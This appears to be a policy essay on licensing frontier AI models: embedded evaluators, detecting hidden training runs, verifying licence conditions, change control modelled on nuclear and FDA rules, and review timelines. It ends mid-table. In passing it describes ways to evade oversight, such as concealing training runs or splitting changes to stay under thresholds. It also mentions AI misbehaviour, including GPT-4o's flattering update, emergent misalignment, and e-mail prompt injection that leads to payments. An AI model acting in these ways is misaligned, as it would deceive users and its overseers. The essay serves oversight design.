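Outside organisations have tested models for dangerous abilities before release for several years. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

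In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November both companies had signed agreements, on very different terms.

| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
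| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer; six people for four months | Approved staff contacts; limits on using what staff say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests; six weeks | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
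| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has moved closer to keeping its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the METR team had started to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that this is roughly the access the company's own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

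The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, looks less independent. Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

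OpenAI has offered much less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before questioning anyone other than approved staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

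The terms include some protections. Apollo can say publicly what it was unable to assess, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes, I think rightly, that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment.

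Even with better terms, six people can't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the METR team will spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents. In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers had six days at OpenAI and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

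Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators narrow their job by trying to verify or disprove specific safety claims the developer has made. This would suit a licence well, because the safety case already contains such claims. Evaluators could still miss a danger the developer never mentioned, so they would also need some time to investigate beyond those claims.

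A public inspector could also avoid much of the argument over secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic worry about what evaluators publish, but a regulator can read a trade secret without publishing it. This matters most for internal use, where Transluce may examine a model but not tell the public what it finds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would put dedicated examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license the outside organisations that assess developers and set standards for those organisations' independence, according to Policy Gradients, a policy blog. Amodei now wants embedded evaluators in legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

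### Could a developer hide a large training run?

Belfield argues that frontier training is hard to hide because it needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. The supply chain is also narrow, with only one to three companies at many steps. By comparison, each type of nuclear equipment covered by the main export-control agreement has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group that thinks a global pause on frontier training is feasible, makes a similar case. They concede that a small model trained on one computer might go undetected, but argue that one well beyond today's best would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The evader would then have to convince the world that all those chips were being used for something else, such as answering customers.

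This is persuasive for runs at the frontier but less so for runs near the legal thresholds. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, which is realistic for the chips Belfield uses as his unit. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 29,000 of them. With cooling, they might draw 40 megawatts. A data centre of that size is large but not unusual, and it could fall below the threshold in S. 5616, the earlier bill covering data centres that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

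The developer could also spread the run over ten sites of 2,900 chips each. The sites would have to combine their results, but if each sent a full copy of a trillion-weight model every six hours, the transfer would take less than half an hour on a 10-gigabit connection. Researchers have trained much smaller models across distant sites, but it is less certain that the method works as well at frontier scale. Electricity bills at ten sites, and the many people who would know about the run, could also still give it away. Falling compute needs are probably the bigger threat to detection. If they fell threefold each year, a run that needs 29,000 chips would need about 1,100 after three years. If they fell sixfold each year, it would need about 130.

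Belfield accepts that his case weakens if algorithms or distributed training improve a lot. I think the easiest place to hide an undeclared run is inside a company that already has a licence. A developer with 500,000 chips could put 29,000 of them on a secret run and report the work as customer traffic, and satellite photographs would not show the difference. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposed remedy, which is to make chips that run existing models efficiently but are not practically useful for training. The world would first have to stop making the present kind.

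Countries would also need to detect each other's runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking chips. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, Just Security, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, claims that constraints on both development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. This claim is easier to accept for development, where inspectors can count chips. An American inspector checking which safeguards a Chinese company applies to its internal models would need the kind of access that OpenAI has not yet given to Apollo.

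### Which licence conditions could a regulator verify today?

The answers below assume that the law gives inspectors a right of entry, which no developer's voluntary agreement does.

| Licence condition | Best available check | Verifiable today? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips are where the developer says | Sales records and site visits | Yes |
| Staff can stop a run quickly | Unannounced drill | Yes |
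| The weights have strong protection | Hired attackers; inspection of access controls | Largely, on the day of the test |
| A declared run stays within its compute limit | Usage records, power use and interviews | Roughly |
| The tested model is the one in service | Fingerprint taken on the serving machines | On the day; afterwards on the developer's word |
| Safeguards stay on for the public | Test accounts that the developer can't recognise | By sample |
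| Safeguards stay on for internal use | Embedded inspectors reading logs | Only in part |
| The developer has reported every incident | Logs and staff | Mostly on the developer's word |
| There are no undeclared runs | Chip tracking, power use and staff | Very large runs, probably; smaller ones, no |
| Nobody has copied the weights | Access logs | No |

A regulator can most easily check conditions that concern buildings, equipment and people, as in a nuclear plant. To check the others, it would depend heavily on employees who are willing to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of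 the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A licensing law would therefore need to let inspectors question any employee in private and forbid the company to punish anyone for answering.

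## Which changes to a licensed model would need new permission?

Permission to release a model covers the version that the regulator examined, but developers keep changing models after release. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in about a year. If every change needed new permission, a developer would need an official's approval to correct a spelling mistake in a model's instructions, but if none did, a developer could get a harmless model approved and then make it dangerous. Nuclear and offshore regulators have the same problem with plants that run for decades, and have detailed rules for it.

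### The American nuclear rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets operators make many changes without asking. The rule, in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, measures each change against the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses showing that it is safe. The operator works through these steps:

1. It checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. Any such change needs a licence amendment.
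2. It screens out whatever has no bearing on safety. Something counts as a "change" only if it affects what a part is designed to do, how people perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. New carpet in the offices doesn't count, but a new procedure for starting a cooling pump might.
3. It answers eight questions about each remaining change. If any answer is yes, the operator must get a licence amendment before going ahead.
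4. If every answer is no, it makes the change and keeps a written evaluation explaining why it needed no amendment. It sends the NRC a summary of these evaluations at least every two years.

The table paraphrases the eight questions and adds a version of each for AI models, for use in an example below.

| Would the change to the plant ... | Would the change to the model ... |
|---|---|
| make an accident already analysed more than minimally more frequent? | make a harmful event in the safety case more than minimally more frequent? |
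| make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction? | make a safeguard more than minimally more likely to fail? |
| make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse? | make such an event more than minimally more harmful? |
| make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse? | make a safeguard's failure more than minimally more harmful? |
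| make a new type of accident possible? | make a new type of harmful event possible? |
| make possible a malfunction with a new result? | let a safeguard fail with a result that the safety case does not consider? |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | exceed or alter a limit in the licence, such as a ceiling on a dangerous ability? |
| depart from the accepted method of evaluation? | rely on different tests from those in the accepted safety case? |

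The word "minimal" dates from a revision in 1999. Before that, operators had to ask whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", and even a tiny increase in the chance of an accident could count as one. NRC (1999) describes the proposal to drop the phrase and allow minimal increases. Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed puts a number on this for the radiation dose that people would receive in an accident:

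largest minimal increase = 0.1 × (regulatory limit − current calculated dose)

If the limit is 25 units and the current figure is 15, the operator may add up to one unit without permission.

The last question in the table stops an operator from making a bad result acceptable by changing the calculation. The operator may alter part of an accepted method if the results are conservative or "essentially the same". A comment on the industry guidance, recorded by the NRC, gives the example of moving a calculation from a mainframe to a workstation, which always changed the results by less than 1%.

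In July 2026 the NRC proposed to relax the rule, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal, and could change some evaluation methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking the new ones. This may be reasonable for reactors, because engineers have decades of measurements to check a method against. But it would be a poor rule for AI, where the tests are new and a developer could choose whichever one makes its update look best.

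Under eCFR's *§ 50.92 Issuance of amendment*, the considerations that govern an original licence also guide the decision to amend it, so an operator does not get an easier standard just because the plant already exists.

### British grading by the worst outcome

Condition 22 of the British nuclear site licence covers changes to existing plant. As with design changes during construction, the licensee grades each modification by its safety significance, and ONR can require the licensee to get its consent. The licensee must document why the modification is safe. ONR's *LC22*, the inspectors' guide to the condition, defines modifications broadly to include repairs, replacements, new procedures, changes to safety-related software and changes to the safety case itself.

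| Category | What could happen if the licensee got it wrong | Usual role of the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A | A large increase in radiological risk, for example a dose above 5 millisieverts off the site | Approves it beforehand |
| 2/B | A significant but smaller increase, mostly confined to the site | Receives information about it |
| 3/C | A minor hazard inside a building | Normally none |
| 4/D | At most a hazard in the immediate work area | None |

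(Five millisieverts is a little under two years' average radiation exposure in Britain.)

The grade depends on what would happen if the licensee designed or carried out the change badly and no safety system worked. ONR allows some licensees limited credit for existing safety systems, but only if the systems are proven and the change clearly does not affect them. A licensee therefore can't put a change in a low category merely because its engineers expect it to go well. Under the American rule, by contrast, the operator estimates what the change will do. This difference is important for AI because the effect of an update can be much harder to estimate than the worst damage the model could do.

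### Offshore rules and the logic they share

A British offshore operator must revise its safety case when appropriate. If the revision makes a material change, the operator must submit it to the regulator, normally at least three months in advance, and it has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The regulations do not define "material". According to official guidance, a change is likely to be material if it alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. The guidance's examples include new activities on the platform and use of the platform beyond its design life. The operator must also review the whole safety case thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary.

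Australia's offshore rules are more specific. An operator must submit a revised safety case if it plans a modification that the current case does not adequately cover, if the platform's activities will differ from those in the case, or if the technical knowledge behind the case is out of date. It must also do so when a series of modifications would together significantly change the risk of a major accident. Even if nothing has changed, the operator must submit a revised case after five years.

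All these regimes start from a safety case or report that the regulator has already accepted. The operator compares each proposed change with that document and decides whether it needs permission. The regulator checks some of those decisions afterwards. This saves the regulator from reviewing every small change, such as a new valve, but the company has an interest in deciding that a change is minor. The written evaluations are the main protection against this. NRC (2001) tells its inspectors that the records must give the basis for each decision that a change needed no approval, and the British inspectors check the grading of a sample of open modifications.

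The same kind of sampling could work for AI. Suppose a developer makes 400 changes a year without asking permission, and 5% of them needed it. A regulator that examines 60 of the changes at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that needed permission. But the regulator needs a complete register of changes to sample from, and its inspectors have to be able to recognise a change that needed permission.

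### What changes in a model in service

The developer can change the weights through further training, or compress them. It can rewrite the standing instructions on how to behave that the model receives before every conversation. It can give the model new tools, such as a web browser, new permissions, such as the right to delete files, or memory of earlier conversations. It can also retrain a classifier, loosen a refusal policy, change the price, or let in new groups of customers. Other companies build their own software around the model and can improve that software without telling the developer.

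A rule that covered only changes to the weights would miss most of these changes, some of which can do serious damage. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Its maker, xAI, blamed an update to the code around the model, not the underlying model itself. The update had been active for 16 hours.

Small changes to the weights can also have surprising effects. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Automated tests and user trials had looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The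 resulting model gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans.

### Eight changes in one month

Suppose the developer in the earlier worked application has finished its training run, and the regulator has approved the model as an online service for office work and programming. The model completed 45% of the simulated network break-ins, as forecast, and the ceiling of 70% still applies. A classifier must block at least 99% of a set of requests for help with attacks, and it blocks 99.2%. The model can search the web and run code in an isolated environment, but it cannot act on a customer's accounts or retain information between conversations.

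Over the next month there are eight changes. The table sorts them using the AI versions of the questions.

| Change | Answers to the eight questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer halves the price | Harm per request stays the same, but the yearly total may double | Unclear |
| It rewrites the standing instructions so that answers are shorter | Probably all no, if the tests of the safeguards give the same results | Developer decides and keeps a record |
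| It fine-tunes the weights on 5,000 conversations to make the model friendlier | Nobody can rule out a new kind of failure | Unclear |
| It lets the model read and send e-mail and make payments | Yes: new types of harmful event become possible | New permission |
| It replaces the classifier with one that interrupts fewer harmless requests and blocks 99.0% of attacks | More attacks get through, though the licence limit still holds | Unclear |
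| It lets the model remember earlier conversations | Yes: an attacker can spread a request over several conversations, and the classifier sees only one at a time | New permission |
| It compresses the weights to save money | All no, if every test gives essentially the same result | Developer decides and keeps a record |
| Another company publishes software with which the model completes 72% of the break-ins | The developer has made no change | Outside the rule |

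The developer would clearly need new permission to let the model use e-mail, even though this changes no weights. The accepted safety case considered a model that could only give people text and code. With e-mail access, the model might follow hidden instructions in a stranger's message to the customer and pay the stranger. The safety case does not analyze that risk.

The friendlier version is much harder to classify. Taken literally, the question about new types of harmful event would require permission for every change to the weights, since nobody can show that such an event is impossible. If the developer only has to consider dangers it can name, almost no small update would need permission, and the GPT-4o update would not have needed it. An engineer who replaces a valve must also consider new accidents but can usually trace which pipes the valve affects, whereas nobody can yet trace the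 effects of changing a model's weights in this way.

British grading is clearer here. The developer would assume that the update goes badly wrong and the model stops refusing harmful requests. If the model is weak at every dangerous task, little harm would result, and the update would belong in a low category. An update to a model that can break into hospital networks would start in the top category. The developer could argue for a lower grade if a separate classifier also blocks attacks and the update clearly does not affect that classifier. This would give the developer a practical reason to keep its safeguards independent of the model.

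Whether the new classifier's effect seems minimal depends on how it is measured. The share of attacks blocked falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the share that gets through rises from 0.8% to 1.0%, so malicious customers succeed a quarter more often. Under the nuclear industry's rule for radiation doses, the developer could use up a tenth of the remaining margin without new permission. The margin here is 0.2 points, so the allowed increase is 0.02 points. The new classifier causes an increase ten times that much, so the change would need permission.

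The eight questions could also miss a weakness that arises if the developer built this classifier from the licensed model. The same trick is then more likely to fool both, so each safeguard might still pass its own tests while the two together protect less. The NRC's newer change rules for other reactor types, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, address this by also requiring permission for "more than a minimal decrease in defense in depth", meaning the layers of protection that back each other up. An AI version should include that requirement too.

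It is unclear whether a price cut that increases use would need new permission, because the safety case could count harm per request or per year. A yearly limit is better for the public, who bear the total harm. But the developer would then have to ask permission when its product became popular, even if it had changed nothing. If both sides agreed in advance on a maximum number of users or requests, they would at least know when the original case stops applying.

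The most serious event of the month is that the other company's software takes the model past its ceiling. The American rule would not cover this, because it applies to what the licensee does. The Australian duty to revise a case when its technical knowledge is out of date comes much closer to covering it. An AI licence would need a similar duty, and it should require the developer to restrict the model while the regulator considers the new case.

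### The triggers already written for AI

Several AI laws and bills have a phrase for a change that is large enough to matter, but the phrases mean different things.

| Rule | What counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on modified models | Another company uses more than a third of the original training compute | That company takes on a provider's duties for the modification |
| EU code of practice | Grounds to think that the justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | An updated report to the AI Office |
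| California SB 53 | A "substantially modified" frontier model | A public report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A significant change in how the model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment | A disclosure |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | "Substantial modifications" | NSA review before deployment |

The EU's one-third rule mainly settles which company is responsible, and it would catch very few changes to a licensed model. Suppose the model in the example has a trillion weights, its original training took 10²⁶ FLOP, and the 5,000 conversations contain 1,000 text fragments each. Fine-tuning on them once takes 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per fragment. The one-third threshold is about a million times higher. Compute can be a sensible first filter for new models, but it is almost useless for sorting small updates.

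The EU's code of practice is better. Companies that sign it promise to update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their argument for accepting its risks. The code's examples include further post-training, access to more tools, and using more computing power when the model answers. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. The code would cover the e-mail permission and probably the memory, as well as changes in how other companies build on the model, which the American nuclear rule would leave out. However, the company itself decides whether its argument is still valid.

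California does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, included a similar duty to report on substantially modified models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft was later split into separate bills, one of which became the FRONTIER Act.

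The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, if that change "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way, and adding a new feature. This covers the e-mail permission well. But the definition is partly circular, because a developer has to know whether a change needs an assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. The definition also concerns changes in deployment, so new weights offered to the same customers in the same way might not count, even if they make the model behave very differently.

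The bill's definition of a frontier model also lists "substantial modification" beside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where it seems to mean extra training. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for the term, which could settle the conflict. As in California, developers would still publish their own process for sorting changes, and they would have to disclose a change rather than wait for permission.

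Only the American AI Security Act would make the developer wait. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would repeat its review before a developer deployed a covered model with substantial modifications. Each review could take 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. If "substantial" were defined broadly enough to cover all eight changes made in a month, reviewing them one after another could take 240 days, even without extensions. If it covered only changes that involved extra training, the developer could give the model permission to use e-mail without a review.

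Another approach is to consider later changes before a model's first release. A bill on Senator Mark Warner's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" a high level of performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Under such a definition, testers would have to fine-tune the model and give it new tools before its first release. If they had already tested it with e-mail, adding e-mail later would need only a short check. However, they couldn't test every tool. The definition might also cover far more models than intended, because almost any strong general-purpose model could be modified into a dangerous one.

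European law has a related gap for machines. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that an outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". Neither the EU's machinery regulation nor its AI Act defines that phrase. A manufacturer whose robot receives new weights every month would have to guess whether this counts as self-evolving behaviour.

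### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid reviewing each update to medical software. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application.

Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it each year on scans from new machines. The protocol would state where the new scans come from, how the company will retrain the program, which separate scans it will use for testing, and how many strokes the new version must find. The company can release the new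 version under the plan only if it passes, and hospitals can then have it at once. The company also can't use the plan to turn its stroke detector into a program that looks for tumours.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning in use. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider set it out in advance and the first assessment covered it.

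A plan for the model in the example could cover compression, new standing instructions, improvements to the classifier, and fine-tuning to change the model's tone. Before each update, the developer might have to show that the model completes no more than 50% of the simulated break-ins, that the classifier still blocks 99% of attacks, and that no new failures appear in a broad set of ordinary conversations. It would then give the update to 1% of customers for two days, watch for problems, and keep the old version ready. The plan would not cover the e-mail permission or the memory.

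Such a plan should also cover urgent repairs. When someone finds a way round a safeguard, the developer should be able to block it within hours and send in the paperwork later. ONR expects nuclear licensees to have a rapid procedure for urgent and temporary modifications, with a time limit and a check that the plant returns to its approved state. An AI developer may well need to switch off a tool for a weekend, and making it wait for permission would benefit nobody.

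General-purpose models are harder to test than medical devices, which weakens the comparison between them. A stroke detector has one job, so a test on several thousand scans measures most of what matters. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so an update can pass every planned test and still go wrong in a way the tests didn't cover, as GPT-4o's did. Suppose each update made under a plan has a 1% chance of causing serious harm that the tests miss. Over 50 updates, the chance of at least one such failure is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A regulator might accept those odds for mild harms that a developer can reverse in a day. If a model's failure could help someone attack a power grid, the regulator would have to limit the plan to changes that leave the weights alone, or require much better evidence that the chance of harm per update is below 1%.

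### Safety cases that stay up to date

Some engineers would go further and use software to keep the whole safety case current. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao argues that developers cannot put a model through years of document-based certification if they deploy new versions weekly or even daily. The paper proposes turning each safety claim into a small record that software can read. The record names the property, describes it in words, and gives the measure, the result, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds. A fingerprint ties the record to one exact version of the file.

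The software then applies set rules as the developer changes or combines parts. For example, training data that contains no personal information does not guarantee that a model trained on it is private, so a new test of the model has to replace the old claim. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. Before each release, an automatic gate compares all the records with a written policy and allows or blocks the release. In Zhao's case study of a system that answers questions from stored documents, the gate blocked versions that broke the policy.

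This would prevent a written safety case from describing a model that no longer exists. It would also give inspectors the complete register of changes they need for sampling. But the gate can only enforce what the policy contains. In one of Zhao's examples, a system counts as "truthful" if its data has a certificate of accuracy and its search tool finds the right documents more than 90% of the time. Such a system could still misreport what the documents say. The rule of taking the lower score can also fail, because two safe parts can be dangerous together. In the example month, e-mail and memory are riskier together than alone, since a stranger's e-mail could plant an instruction that the model remembers and follows weeks later.

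Locherer and colleagues recommend safety performance indicators, which check whether the claims in a safety argument remain true while the system is running. For a camera that detects people near a machine, an ordinary performance measure would be the share of people it finds. A safety indicator might instead sound an alarm after the camera misses a person in five frames in a row, because the safety argument depends on this not happening. Engineers then look for the cause and update the system.

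For an AI licence, one indicator could be the number of working attacks that testers find each week, and another could be the model's score on the break-in test with the best published software. The second would have caught the outside company's software in the example, which no rule about the developer's own changes could have done. Indicators are least useful for rare disasters, because a developer may see nothing unusual until the first one happens.

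A constantly changing safety case also makes it unclear what the regulator has accepted. If the developer can rewrite the claims as well as the evidence, it can lower its own standard without telling anyone. The regulator could instead approve the claims, the limits and the rules for updating, and let the developer update the evidence under those rules. Changing any approved part would need new permission, much as changing the technical specifications does at an American nuclear plant.

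### Many small changes

A developer can stay within the rules on every update and still end up with a very different model. Suppose a rule ignores any update that raises some risk by less than 1%. A developer that releases an update every week, each just under that limit, would raise the risk by about two-thirds in a year.

The American nuclear rule lets small changes add up, because eCFR counts earlier changes as part of the updated safety report against which the operator measures the next one. The fixed limits provide some protection. Suppose the developer in the example may use a tenth of the remaining margin with each update. The first update can raise the break-in score from 45% to 47.5%, and the steps get smaller as the score approaches the 70% ceiling. The score could be about 61% after ten updates and about 67% after twenty. It never reaches the ceiling, but the model loses most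 of its safety margin without any one update needing permission.

Random variation in the tests makes gradual change harder to detect. If each test consists of 400 attempted break-ins, two versions of equal ability could easily differ by up to seven percentage points by chance, so an update that adds two points would look like no change. A developer that compares each version only with the one before could make twelve such updates, raising the score to 69%, and report no significant difference each time. If it also compared each version with the one the regulator accepted, it would probably detect the trend after four or five updates.

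A related problem is that a licensee may deliberately split a large change into smaller ones. ONR tells inspectors to check that licensees don't inappropriately divide high-category modifications, and to consider the combined effect of staged changes. It also expects licensees to keep a register of all current and planned modifications, so that two teams don't make conflicting changes to the same equipment. Eight changes to a model in a month make 28 possible pairs, and few developers would test all of them. A regulator could ask for tests of the pairs that share a tool, a safeguard or a source of data, and for one full set of tests on the model at the end of the month.

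The developer would also need to return periodically for a complete review, as offshore operators do every five years. That interval would be far too long for AI models, since many would leave the market before their first review. The EU's code of practice generally expects companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

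## Can reviews keep pace with AI release cycles?

Between 1 and 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released three frontier models. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, allows up to 18 months to review the plans for one reactor. If an AI regulator took that long to review a model, OpenAI would have about nine newer ones ready by the time it got a decision, at its 2026 release pace. Official review times need to be read with care, though, because a figure can be a legal limit, a regulator's target or the time a review actually took, and regulators often start counting late.

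### How long nuclear and offshore reviews take

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months. The order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), allows at most 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision to keep an existing reactor running. A 2024 statute had set a 25-month limit for new reactors, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Proposed Rule Seeks to Streamline and Accelerate Adjudicatory Proceedings*. In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to finish the new rules by the 23 November deadline (Nuclear News).

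The table sets these limits beside targets and results, with British and Australian reviews for comparison.

| Review | Limit or notice period | Regulator's target | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence to build and operate a new reactor | 25 months by statute; 18 months under the 2025 order | 18 months | – |
| US construction permit, TerraPower | 18 months under the order, which came a year into the review | 27 months, later cut to about 19 | 22 months |
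| US construction permit, Clinch River | 18 months under the order | 18 months | 14 months |
| US review of an existing plant, Robinson | 12 months under the order | 12 months | Under 12 months |
| US licence amendment | Fixed deadline ordered, length left to the NRC | 12 months for most; 1 month in an emergency | – |
| British design assessment, UK HPR1000 reactor | None | – | Five years |
| British consent for first concrete, Hinkley Point C | None | – | About three months |
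| British offshore safety case, new production platform | Operator submits six months before operation | – | – |
| British offshore safety case, material change | Operator submits three months before the change | – | – |
| Australian offshore safety case | 90 days for a new case; 30 days for a revision | – | – |

The American targets cover only part of an applicant's wait. NRC's *NEIMA Milestone Schedules of Requested Activities of the Commission* measures the time from the day the agency accepts an application as complete enough to review to the staff's final safety evaluation. For Long Mott, a planned gas-cooled plant in Texas, acceptance alone took six weeks, according to dates published by the NRC, which is longer than most of the full reviews proposed for AI models. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and got its approval in March 2026. NRC (2026)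 correctly announced that the staff had finished the technical review in less than 18 months, but the company had waited two years.

Much of the work also happens before the formal review begins. TerraPower spent years in discussions with the NRC before applying, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. The Tennessee Valley Authority already had a site permit from 2019 when the NRC began its 14-month review of the Clinch River reactor (*NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). Neither company may run its reactor until it has a separate operating licence, so these review times cover only one of several approvals.

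The Clinch River review may have gone faster because the plant will use a boiling-water reactor, a type the NRC knows well. TerraPower's design was the first not cooled by ordinary water that the agency had approved for construction in over 40 years. With only two cases, and a presidential order issued during one of them, it is hard to be sure how much of the difference in speed was due to novelty. But a frontier model is nearly always closer in novelty to TerraPower's reactor than to Clinch River's.

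It is also too early to tell whether the faster reviews are good ones, because neither reactor has run yet. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn that unrealistic timetables put undue pressure on regulators to license new designs, which casts doubt on the safety of those designs. They trace much of the pressure to AI companies, which want the electricity. The NRC's chairman calls the Clinch River decision "rigorous and credible".

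Offshore regulators work much faster. Australia's regulator has 90 days to decide on a new safety case and 30 days for a revised one. This shows that specialists can assess a serious safety argument in a month, though in those cases they have already accepted an earlier version and may have inspected the platform for years. A regulator would lack that familiarity with a new frontier model unless it had followed the model's development.

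### How often developers release models

The table covers main releases by OpenAI and Anthropic from March to September 2026.

| Model | Release | Days since the company's previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
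| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |

OpenAI averaged 61 days between releases, or six releases a year. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have come next. Anthropic averaged only 35 days, but it was alternating between two lines of models. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5. These figures cover only half a year, which included several pauses in training, so neither company was necessarily releasing models as fast as it could.

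American proposals for reviewing AI models mostly allow about a month.

| Proposal or event | Time for review | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of the June 2026 executive order | 90 days, voluntary | – |
| Executive Order 14409, as signed | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Developer may release |
| Secure AI Act (bill) | At least 21 days | Developer may release |
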